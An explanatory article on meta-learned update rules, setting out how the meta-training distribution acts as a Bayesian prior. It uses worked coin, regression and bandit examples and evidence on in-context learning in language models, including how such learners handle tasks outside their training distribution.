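# Inductive biases inherited by meta-learned update rules and learned optimizers

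## What is a meta-learned update rule?

An update rule is the procedure that determines how a machine-learning system changes in response to data. Engineers usually write this rule. The most common one, gradient descent, works out which way a small change to each of a network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) would reduce the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, instead produces the rule by training on many tasks. The resulting meta-learned update rule turns new data into changed predictions, behaviour or weights. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that the assumptions which make fast learning possible in such a system come from the tasks, whereas a conventional design has them built in.

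The idea predates its use in neural networks. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes an early experiment in which monkeys chose between two objects, which were replaced with a new pair every six trials. Only one object in each pair brought a reward, regardless of its position. The best policy was to guess on the first trial and use the outcome to choose correctly on the other five. The monkeys learned this policy only after seeing many different pairs, and by then they could learn a new pair from a single trial. Their policy assumed that the reward depended on the object and not on its position.

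### Two loops

A network might train on thousands of small sorting problems. Each problem supplies a few labelled photographs of two kinds of animal, such as cats and horses in one and otters and badgers in the next, and the network has to label more photographs of the same two kinds. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version with only ten images per species, which is too few to train an ordinary classifier properly. But the problems have a lot in common, because in each one the network must find the animal in the picture and use its ears, nose and outline to classify it.

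The inner loop is learning within one problem, using the update rule. The outer loop, also called meta-training, runs across the problems. After each inner loop, it checks how well the network labels the held-back photographs and adjusts the update rule so that the network learns better next time. The meta-training distribution is the collection of problems and how often each one appears. After meta-training, the update rule is tested on a problem outside the collection, such as telling lynxes from foxes. The inner loop runs on a few labelled examples, and the network's accuracy on the remaining photographs measures how well it learns with that rule.

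In symbols, let θ stand for everything the outer loop adjusts, Dₖ for the examples in task k, and φₖ for what the inner loop makes of them. The update rule U and the aim of the outer loop are then

φₖ = U(Dₖ; θ)

choose θ to minimize (1/K) Σₖ Lₖ(φₖ)

where Lₖ is the error on task k and K the number of tasks. Training a single network on all the tasks pooled together would look for one φ that serves every task. Here each task gets its own φₖ and the tasks share only θ. For this reason Chen, Jose and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Limited Samples*, say that meta-training data optimize a shared inductive bias and not a shared model.

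Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that to gain this speed, meta-learning needs far more data up front than standard learning. They add that it fits a learning algorithm to the meta-training tasks, which may make the algorithm worse on other tasks.

### Where the rule keeps what it learns

Update rules of this kind differ in what θ and φ are, and so in where the knowledge about a new task ends up.

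A meta-learned update rule may store what it learns in activations, the temporary values a network computes as it processes an input. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory state from step to step, on randomly generated reinforcement learning problems, in which an agent learns from rewards. The network received its own past actions and rewards as inputs. Its memory persisted across all attempts at one problem and was reset before the next. The weights therefore hold the learning algorithm, and the activations hold the information gathered so far about the current problem. In a test on ten slot machines with unknown payout rates and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed method with optimality guarantees, and 49.9 for random play. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned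 less than the Gittins index, 438.9 compared with 463.7.

Large language models do something similar without anyone having drawn up a list of tasks. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3, a transformer (the network design behind most language models) with 175 billion weights, between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task in its input text. GPT-3 continued the pattern with no change to its weights. They named this in-context learning and identified it as an inner loop. The outer loop was ordinary training to predict text, and text contains many passages in which the same small task recurs. The term applies whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognizes one it met in training, and they left open which of these happens.

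The inner loop can work differently from the outer loop that produced it. Gradient descent may train a network's weights slowly, while the procedure running in the network's activations learns from one example. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on language and neural networks, that procedure can also have inductive biases that the outer loop lacks.

A learned optimizer stores knowledge about a task in the weights of the network it trains. Gradient descent changes a weight w by the rule w ← w − αg, where g is the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to w) and α is a step size. A learned optimizer replaces the term αg with the output of a second, trained network, which takes in the gradient and often other statistics. This second network has its own weights, θ. The weights it changes, φ, persist after training on the task ends. Discovered reinforcement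 learning rules also change weights. A trained network turns an agent's record of actions and rewards into the targets, or the loss, used to update the agent. These rules often work slowly, and Beck and colleagues class them as "many-shot" methods, where the inner loop may run for thousands of episodes or more and the goal is a general-purpose algorithm.

A third option is to learn only the starting point. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method of this type, MAML. Its inner loop is plain gradient descent from a shared set of initial weights θ. For task i, with one step,

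θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. The outer loop then moves the initial weights themselves:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The second line evaluates the error at the adapted weights θᵢ′, on fresh examples from the task, but takes the gradient with respect to the original θ. This requires differentiating through the inner step, which itself contains a gradient. The initial weights need to do well on a task only after one or a few steps. In the animal example, MAML would find initial weights from which eight labelled photographs are enough to learn to separate lynxes from foxes. The update rule includes both the gradient step, which people wrote, and the initial weights, which are learned in training, because both determine how a given set of examples changes the network.

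### Why every learner needs a bias

A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one generalization rather than another that fits the data equally well. For example, two learners might be given the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and asked to predict the value at x = 4. One fits the simplest polynomial it can, the line y = x, and predicts 4. The other favors cubics, fits y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), and predicts 10. Both curves pass through all three points, so the data don't favor either one.

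Which bias is better depends on the world. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) describes a learner that must learn which blocks stay put on a table. It has seen a small blue cube stay and a small red sphere roll off. A learner that forms its concepts from size and colour will expect a small blue sphere to stay, while one that uses shape will correctly expect it to roll. The two examples gave no reason to prefer shape over colour.

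A learner needs some bias to make predictions. Suppose each of four blocks is either stable or unstable, and the learner is given the answers for three. Both answers for the fourth block fit that data, so without a preference between them the learner has no basis for a prediction. But if all sixteen ways of labelling the four blocks are equally likely, every learner gets the fourth right half the time, whatever its preference. The "no free lunch" theorems generalize this. Gordon and desJardins note that no learner beats another when averaged uniformly over all possible problems, though one may well beat another on a particular distribution of problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit it. Meta-learning goes further and tries to learn the bias from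 a sample of the problems.

An inductive bias can rule out some solutions entirely or only make a learner prefer others. A learner restricted to straight lines, for example, can never fit a curve. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) favors the second kind, which he calls soft inductive biases. His example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, so the fit stays straight unless the data require a curve. The difference matters for learned rules because more data can overcome a preference but not a restriction.

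### The same thing in probabilities

Bayesian statistics gives this a precise form. The prior is the learner's belief in each hypothesis before the data. The likelihood is the probability it assumes the data would have if a given hypothesis were true. The posterior is the belief after the data, and it is proportional to the product of the two:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The support of the prior is the set of hypotheses to which it gives more than zero probability. If a hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against its rival, ten observations that are each twice as probable under it as under its rival bring the odds to about even, since ten doublings multiply them by 1,024. No evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis outside the support, because updating multiplies a prior probability of zero.

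Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, define support over possible datasets instead of hypotheses and distinguish two ways a learner can fail. If the truth lies outside the model's hypothesis space, the posterior narrows around a wrong answer as data arrive. The posterior does not narrow efficiently around a good answer when the hypothesis space includes the truth but the model spreads probability too evenly across that space.

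Exact Bayesian calculation usually requires too much computation to be practical. Amortized inference does the computation in advance, by training a network to output in one pass what the calculation would give. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses, each from a coin of unknown bias. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss, after h heads in n tosses, is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so after three heads in a row the chance of a fourth is 4/5. The trained network updated its forecasts through its memory, with its weights fixed, and the pattern of its memory states closely resembled the table of head and tail counts that the exact solution uses. It learned to do this without being given the formula or the prior. The next section explains how this kind of training turns a collection of tasks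 into a prior.

### Learning what people want

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, corrections or statements, and acts on the inference. It needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what they want. The human model serves as the likelihood in this inference.

The usual one for pairwise choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952. It gives each option a a score r(a), and sets the probability that a person picks a over b at

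P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the formula to people who compared pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, and treated the scores as a hidden reward that explains their judgments. It has since become the default for training language models on human comparisons.

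Few people take it literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls it a local approximation and says that using it doesn't commit anyone to the view that values are a single number. It does rule out some patterns of preference, however, because no set of scores can make a person likely to choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. And when people in the video study marked two clips as impossible to compare, the researchers left that pair out of the data.

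A value learner's prior and its model of the human together determine how fast it learns. Suppose the learner is 90% confident that a user prefers short answers, gives the other 10% to long ones, and assumes that the preferred kind scores two points higher. If the user picks a long answer, the learner's confidence in "short" drops to about 55%, and a second such choice lowers it to 14%. If the learner instead assumes a gap of only 0.2 points, it treats the user's choices as mostly noise. With the same prior, it then needs eleven such choices in a row before it considers "long" more likely.

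### The frozen rule

A meta-learned value learner would get both its prior and its human model from the outer loop. When the outer loop stops, the update rule is frozen and only inner-loop learning continues. Researchers normally test such systems this way. In Hoppmann and Scholz's scheme, the knowledge common to all tasks stays fixed while the parameters for each new task adapt. A frozen rule can still be a very capable learner. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that when the inner loop runs in a network's activations, the network can keep learning with every weight frozen.

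But it does not change how it learns. If the value learner above clears its memory between users, it starts each new user at nine-to-one odds in favour of short answers, even if the last thousand users all wanted long ones. Gordon and desJardins would call this a static bias, which is fixed when learning begins, as opposed to a dynamic bias, which the system can alter as it learns. They add that a system for shifting biases is itself another bias. A frozen rule might therefore revise some of its assumptions within a task, if meta-training gave it a way to do so, but the outer loop will have fixed which assumptions it can revise and how much evidence that takes. If the rule cannot represent what a user wants, more feedback may only make it more confident in a wrong answer.

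## Why does the meta-training distribution act as a prior?

If the value learner just described were meta-trained, its nine-to-one odds in favour of short answers would reflect its training users, nine in ten of whom wanted short answers. The network would come to use that proportion as a prior by learning to predict well, without being explicitly programmed to do so.

For example, suppose a network trains on 1,000 sequences of coin tosses, 800 from fair coins and 200 from two-headed ones, and sees only the tosses. About 200 of the fair-coin sequences and all 200 sequences from two-headed coins start with two heads. Of these 400 sequences, about 300 continue with a third head (100 from fair coins and 200 from two-headed ones). The network's best forecast after two heads is therefore a 75% chance of another head.

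Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Two heads are four times as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, so prior odds of four to one for a fair coin become even odds. The chance of another head is then 75%, the midpoint between 50% and 100%. As Ortega and colleagues put it, the sampling process has already filtered the training data through Bayes' rule, and the network only has to fit the frequencies.

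### The derivation

Their proof uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. Log loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If an event happens, a predictor that gave it a 75% probability has a loss of 0.42 bits, and one that gave it 25% has a loss of 2 bits.

Let P(k) be the share of task k in the meta-training distribution, P(x | k) the probability that task k produces the sequence x, and Q(x) the probability that the predictor gives to x. The expected loss is

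L(Q) = Σₖ P(k) Σₓ P(x | k) [−log Q(x)]

The predictor does not know k, so Q(x) is the same whichever task produced x. Summing over the tasks first gives

L(Q) = −Σₓ P(x) log Q(x), where P(x) = Σₖ P(k) P(x | k)

Here P(x) is how often x turns up across the whole of meta-training. Adding and subtracting log P(x) splits the loss into two terms:

L(Q) = −Σₓ P(x) log P(x) + Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The first term does not depend on the predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. The best predictor therefore assigns every sequence a probability equal to its overall frequency in meta-training.

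To forecast one step ahead, this predictor divides the probability of the sequence including the next observation by the probability of the sequence so far. The result is

Q(next | past) = Σₖ P(k | past) P(next | k, past)

with P(k | past) ∝ P(k) P(past | k)

The forecast in the first line is the posterior predictive distribution. The second line is Bayes' rule, with the meta-training distribution P(k) as its prior. The likelihood P(past | k) also comes from meta-training, because it describes how the training tasks generated their data.

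In practice, the outer loop approximates the expected loss by sampling tasks and sequences, and the network never sees a task label. For the result to hold, some setting of the weights must reproduce the ideal predictor, and training must find it. The network's memory must also be large enough to store the information from the past that matters for prediction. For coin flips, this is just the number of heads and the number of tails. But Ortega and colleagues note that when no two histories are equivalent, the number of histories the memory must distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

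The derivation also limits how much extra loss a task's rarity in training can cause. Since P(x) is at least P(k) P(x | k), the ideal predictor's total loss on a sequence from task k exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most log [1/P(k)], however long the sequence. This excess is at most 1 bit if task k makes up half of the training distribution and at most 10 bits if it makes up one part in 1,024, but it has no limit if the task's share is zero.

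### Coins and straight lines

The Beta distribution describes collections of coins with different biases. Beta(1,1) makes every bias equally common, while Beta(20,20) puts about 95% of coins between 35% and 65% heads. For a rule trained on Beta(a,b) coins, the earlier forecast after h heads in n tosses, (h + 1)/(n + 2), becomes

P(heads next) = (a + h) / (a + b + n)

as if the rule had already seen a heads and b tails. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a rule trained on Beta(1,1) coins predicts heads with probability 8/12, or 0.67. One trained on Beta(20,20) coins predicts 27/50, or 0.54. Each forecast is the best available for the coins that produced the rule. If the coin keeps landing heads 70% of the time, the second rule needs 200 tosses to reach the forecast that the first one made after 10.

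Regression works in a similar way. Suppose that in every training task the output is y = w·x + noise. The task's weights w come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance s², and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². After some examples, minus the logarithm of the posterior for w is, up to a constant,

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / (2σ²) + |w|² / (2s²)

Multiplying by 2σ² leaves the best w where it was and gives

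Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ|w|², with λ = σ²/s²

This is ridge regression, which fits a line while penalizing large weights. The posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, which gives the best prediction under squared error. The optimal meta-learned rule is therefore ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the weight variance.

With one input and the single example x = 1, y = 3, the estimated slope is 3/(1 + λ), where λ is the ratio of noise variance to weight variance. A rule trained on tasks with noise variance 0.25 and weight variance 1 estimates a slope of 2.4. If the training noise variance was 4 instead, the rule estimates 0.6. Someone running ridge regression can change λ when the data look cleaner than expected. In a meta-learned rule, λ results from the network's weights, so there may be no single number to adjust. The point estimate depends only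 on the ratio, but the width of the forecast depends on each variance, so the rule encodes both.

### When the outer loop rewards actions

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so it has to decide how much to explore to find out which task it is in. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to meta-train such an agent. The first requires an expert that knows the best action in every training task. The network learns to predict the expert's action from the history alone, using log loss. The same derivation then applies, and the agent picks each action with the posterior probability that the expert would pick it, which is a form of Thompson sampling. During training the network has to take its own actions, because the expert's actions would reveal the task.

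Without an expert, the outer loop maximizes the total reward averaged over sampled tasks. The value of action a after history h is then

V(h, a) = Σᵣ P(r | h, a) [r + maxₐ′ V(h′, a′)]

where r is the reward, h′ is the history after a and r, and P(r | h, a) averages over tasks with their posterior weights. The value is zero once the episode ends. Researchers call a policy that maximizes it Bayes-adaptive. RL², the recurrent network from the previous section, trained on total reward across sampled problems, so this is the policy it approximates if training succeeds. Nobody adds a bonus for exploring. An action that reveals something is worth more only because it improves the choices that follow it.

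The prior therefore determines whether exploration is worthwhile. Suppose an agent has two pulls to use on two slot machines. The first is known to pay out 52% of the time, and the second has an unknown payout probability drawn from a Beta distribution with a mean of 50%. Playing the first machine twice earns 1.04 payouts on average. If the prior for the second machine is Beta(1,1), a win on it raises its expected payout probability to 67%. The agent can try it first, stay after a win and switch after a loss, for an average of 1.09 payouts. If the prior is Beta(20,20), a win raises the expected probability only to 51%, so the agent should switch to the first machine even after a win. Trying the second machine first then earns only 1.02 payouts on average, so an optimal agent never tries it and never learns its true payout rate, which might be 100%.

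Reward also constrains an agent's beliefs less than log loss does, since two sets of beliefs that lead to the same actions earn the same reward. In *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, De Vries, He and colleagues (2025) studied what RL²-type recurrent agents represent by fitting a bell curve around the agent's memory state, with a width that depends on how sensitive the network is to changes in that state. The agents were overconfident, with narrow curves even though the estimates had not settled. The method, as they acknowledge, imposes a Bayesian model on networks that were not built around one, so some of the mismatch may come from the measurement. They also note that such agents often earn more reward than agents designed to track a full distribution.

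### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian agents

The derivation describes the best possible predictor, and a trained network might not come close to it. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested how close trained networks come on 14 kinds of task simple enough to compute the exact Bayesian solution. Ten were prediction tasks and four were bandits, the slot-machine problems above.

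| Task | Distributions that generated the training tasks |
|---|---|
| Predict a coin | Beta(1,1); Beta(0.5,0.5); Beta(1,5) |
| Predict a three-sided die | Dirichlet(1,1,1); Dirichlet(1,1,0.1); Dirichlet(0.5,0.5,0.5) |
| Predict exponentially distributed numbers | Gamma(1,0.5); Gamma(5,1) |
| Predict Gaussian numbers with an unknown mean | Normal(0,1); Normal(1,1) |
| Two machines that pay or do not pay | Beta(1,1) for both; Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) |
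| Two machines with Gaussian payouts | Normal(0,1) for both; Normal(0,0.1) for both |

(The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to more than two outcomes, and the Gamma covers positive rates.)

Mikulik and colleagues trained ten LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what stays in memory, for each of the 14 kinds of task. They trained the prediction networks to minimize log loss and the bandit networks to maximize reward. Each episode lasted 20 steps, after which a new task began. They tested the networks on 500 episodes.

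They compared behaviour first. For prediction, they gave the network and the exact solution the same observations and summed the KL divergence between their forecasts. For bandits, they compared rewards, because several different policies can be optimal. In both cases the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact agents. Separate training runs differed early on and then converged on the Bayesian solution. In the plotted examples, the match also held for 30 steps, though training episodes had lasted only 20.

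Agents that behave similarly could still work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a test from computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns each state of the second into a state of the first, with the same outputs and transitions. They trained a small network to do the translating in each direction. The exact agent simulated the LSTM very well, but the reverse was not always true. They suspect this is because the LSTM keeps more information than it needs. The exact agent ends up in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the LSTM may not.

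The outputs are the more informative part of this test, because states that translate well don't by themselves show that a network has learned to update. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had such states, probably because a large random network maps almost every history to a distinct state.

Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks without a recurrent memory, which saw only a fixed window of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. With a window as long as the episode, these networks nearly matched the LSTM on some tasks, including the die and the low-noise Gaussian, but levelled off below it on others. A network's prior thus depends on what it can remember as well as on its tasks. These results are good evidence that training can reach the Bayesian solution when that solution is simple and the network has enough capacity for it. Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge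 that harder problems may not meet either condition.

### From coin tosses to text

The argument may apply even to language models, whose training text nobody divides into tasks. Ortega and colleagues show how a single stream of data can supply the tasks. If the stream is long enough, a predictor with finitely many memory states must return to at least one of them repeatedly. Each stretch between two visits to that state then works like a separate episode that starts from the same memory, and the state of the world at the start of the episode acts as the hidden task. They warn that it is hard to control what a system learns to learn in this way.

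*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to apply the idea to language models. In this account, each document has a hidden concept that sets the probabilities of moving from one kind of word to the next. Biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents has to infer the concept, and it can also infer the concept from a prompt that lists names and nationalities.

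Such a prompt is itself improbable, since a biography of Einstein rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor still identifies the right concept as the number of examples grows, if each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. They assumed that the training distribution includes the prompt's concept.

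They tested this on artificial text with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. In-context learning worked, but it failed when they trained on a single concept, when the transitions between words were random, and on concepts absent from training. One result fits the theory less well. With the smallest vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer predicted held-out documents slightly better than an LSTM did, with a loss of 1.33 against 1.35, but got only 85% of the prompts right, compared with the LSTM's 96%. Prompts are rare sequences, so models with similar average loss on the training distribution could still behave differently on them.

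Xie and colleagues assumed a perfectly trained model. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, bounded the error of one trained on limited data. Under squared error, the expected error of any in-context learner splits exactly into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor. Better pretraining can shrink the gap but not the variance, which only more examples in the prompt can reduce.

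For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, the Bayes gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

leaving out logarithmic factors. N is the number of training prompts and p the number of examples in each. The network summarizes the examples with m features, d is the dimension of one example, and α measures how smooth the ideal predictor is. More features allow a closer approximation but take more data to fit. The last term does not contain p, so longer prompts cannot make up for having seen too few tasks.

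The second part of their result covers mixtures of task types, such as linear and non-linear regression. The posterior variance is at most the error of the best method for the true type, plus a term for not yet knowing the type, which shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Part of this term is proportional to (1 − q)/q, where q is the share of the true type in meta-training. Lowering q from a half to a hundredth multiplies that part by 99. Offsetting this takes about 9/D more examples, where D is the evidence each example gives against the closest wrong type. A rare type therefore takes longer to recognize, but in this setting a few more examples are enough.

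In experiments with an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer, a formula that combined N and p accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured gap, while formulas with only one of them accounted for at most 3%. The model's error stayed close to that of the ideal predictor and, after a few examples, approached that of a predictor that knew the task type in advance. The tasks and test prompts came from the same mixture as the training data.

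### The martingale objection

Large language models train on text that wasn't sampled from a known prior, so researchers cannot compare their predictions with an exact Bayesian solution. They can test for properties that any Bayesian learner must have, such as the martingale property. If the order of the observations doesn't matter (the data are exchangeable), a Bayesian learner's average forecast must stay the same when it fills in missing observations from its own predictions. If the average changed, the learner would be drawing conclusions from data it had made up. For example, after 7 heads in 10 tosses, the Beta(1,1) rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. Simulating one more toss from this forecast changes the probability to 9/13 after a head and 8/13 after a tail. Weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, these average to 2/3.

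*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports this test on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model was given a list of observations and continued it many times, and the continuations were compared with those of a Bayesian reference model. When the models were given 50 coin tosses and generated 25 more, most passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when they generated 100 more. On Gaussian data, every model except GPT-3.5 failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients with a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

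The short continuations are the fairer test, because small errors add up over longer ones. As Falck and colleagues explain, a model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and 63% within 100. Even so, the Gaussian failures were large and occurred with continuations of 50 numbers.

Failures of the martingale test rule out a learner that treats the observations as interchangeable. The log-loss result implies something different, that a model will approach the posterior predictive of its own training text. In ordinary text the order of a list often matters, since numbers rise, repeat or stop. Xie and colleagues' artificial documents are not exchangeable either, and reordering the same four examples changed accuracy there by 10 to 40 percentage points. An ideal Bayesian predictor of text could fail the martingale test for the same reason.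 The failures can therefore be consistent with the theory, but they are still a problem for anyone who wants the model to ignore the order of a set of patients or user choices.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models are not exactly Bayesian on exchangeable data and ask how much the failures cost. They prove that the extra log loss from using one arbitrary order splits into the loss that would remain after averaging over orders and a penalty for not averaging. After 256 observations, the 14-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen2.5 came within 0.011 bits per toss of the exact Bayesian forecast for coins, and within 0.022 bits for a four-way choice. (The scores mix in 1% of uniform guessing, to avoid infinite losses.)

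By then, however, the prior hardly matters. After 179 heads in 256 tosses, the Beta(1,1) and Beta(20,20) rules forecast 0.70 and 0.67, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.002 bits. A model within 0.011 bits could have either prior. Chlon and colleagues' tests with few observations are more informative about the prior. In these tests, the language model gives some probability to symbols it has not yet seen, as a Bayesian would, whereas a predictor that repeats the observed frequencies gives them none.

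Later work on transformers treats approximate agreement as the normal case. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) notes that trained models typically generate sequences that are only approximately exchangeable, and relies on weaker conditions. The test can be hard to run on agents. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) reports that the test cannot be applied directly to DPT, a transformer that learns to predict good actions, because it needs continuations drawn from the model's own forecasts. The study builds two variants of DPT that can produce them.

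### What "behaves as if Bayesian" establishes

If a network's forecasts match a Bayesian calculation, the network weighs evidence correctly on the histories tested, but the match does not always reveal its prior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example from regression with two unknown weights and a single observation. A Gaussian prior and a prior that favours weights near zero lead to the same average prediction for a new input, but one forecast has a single peak and the other has two. Comparing only the averages would therefore not distinguish the two learners.

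Their own method recovers the prior from sequences the network generates. They start a transformer trained on coin flips with no data, let it produce many long sequences, and record the proportion of heads in each. The distribution of these proportions is the prior the network actually uses. For a transformer trained on coins with biases drawn from Beta(1,1), it closely matched Beta(1,1). When they began with 5 heads and 27 tails, the distribution matched the exact posterior, Beta(6,28). This is more direct evidence than a match between forecasts, because it checks the prior and the updating separately.

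Researchers used the same method to confirm that a network's prior can differ from its training tasks. When they train a transformer on a fixed list of tasks, the ideal prior covers only those tasks. Transformers learn roughly this prior when the list is short. As the list grows, they shift towards the broader distribution from which the researchers drew the tasks, even though a prior limited to the list would give a lower training loss. The learned prior then depends on the network's own inductive biases as well as the meta-training distribution.

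The loss also weights each history by how often it occurs. When a network is trained on Beta(20,20) coins, twenty heads in a row occur in about one of every 40,000 sequences, so a poor forecast after such a run adds almost nothing to the training loss. The derivation doesn't constrain the network's forecasts on histories that never occur in training.

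## What happens when a new task is outside that distribution?

A meta-trained coin predictor may be given a kind of coin that was absent from its training, or so rare that it hardly affected the loss. More data eventually make up for a low prior probability, but never for a probability of zero. The predictor may also receive an input that no training task could have produced. For such an input, Bayes' rule may no longer describe what the network does.

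### A task with zero probability

Suppose half of the training coins land heads 30% of the time and the other half 70%. The ideal rule's forecast for heads is again an average, weighted by the probability of each kind of coin given the flips so far. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. The forecast is 58% after one head, 69.4% after five in a row and 69.99% after ten. It never exceeds 70%, even if the coin always lands heads.

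The rule can also assign a high probability to one kind of coin when the coin is of neither kind. After 52 heads and 48 tails from a fair coin, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, in favour of the 0.7-coin, and the rule forecasts a 69% chance of heads. If the counts were reversed, the same odds would favour the 0.3-coin.

The extra loss depends on how far the new coin is from the training coins. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a forecast of 70% adds 0.17 bits of log loss per toss, however long the tosses continue. If it lands heads 71% of the time, the same forecast adds only about 0.0003 bits, although neither coin was in training. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves a general bound of this kind, in which a model's expected error on new tasks is at most its error on the training distribution plus a term proportional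 to the Wasserstein distance between the two task distributions. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

Prompting a frozen model has the same limit. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs on coins of every bias. They then searched for a six-step prefix that would adapt the network to a new collection, in which half the coins landed heads 20% of the time and half 80%. No prefix made the forecasts optimal. Both biases were within the training range, but every sequence of tosses turns the training prior, Beta(1,1), into a posterior with a single peak, and the new collection needs a prior with two. Retraining the network's weights solved the problem.

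A system can sometimes solve a task that has zero prior probability by splitting it into familiar steps. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) analyse a model that follows a given plan in which every step was a training task. Each step has a positive prior probability, and the error on the whole task is at most the sum of the errors on the steps. They tested this on seven-digit addition with Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model. One plan used six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplication by ten, and the model's confidence stayed fairly steady from step to step. Another plan included seven-digit additions as steps and did worse than asking for the answer directly. The operations in the successful plan had each received 10,000 extra training examples, so the comparison mainly confirms that a plan needs steps the model can already do.

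### A task with very low probability

Now suppose that all the training coins were fair except for one in a million, which landed heads 90% of the time, and that the new coin is of this rare kind. Each head multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average gain in log odds per toss is

0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368

The KL divergence between the two coins, measured with natural logarithms, is 0.368 per toss. The log odds against the rare coin start at ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, so the ideal rule needs about 13.8/0.368 ≈ 38 tosses to reach even odds.

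The forecast hardly moves for most of that time. It is 50.1% after 18 heads in 20 tosses and 52.4% after 27 in 30. It then rises to 78.5% after 36 heads in 40 tosses and 89.6% after 45 in 50. Someone who stopped watching after 20 tosses might conclude that the rule could not learn about this coin.

The delay depends less on how rare the task is than on how closely it resembles the common ones. If the biased coin were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the rule would need only 19 more tosses. If it were one in a million but landed heads 60% of the time, each toss would provide only 0.02 nats of evidence, and the rule would need about 690 tosses.

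The choice of examples in a prompt matters for the same reason. Tong and colleagues point out that "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", whereas "Australia → Sydney" rules out the first. In one test, language models saw eight examples and then had to name the sport associated with a country. Qwen3-235B got 20% right when the examples fitted several rules and 60% when they pointed clearly to one.

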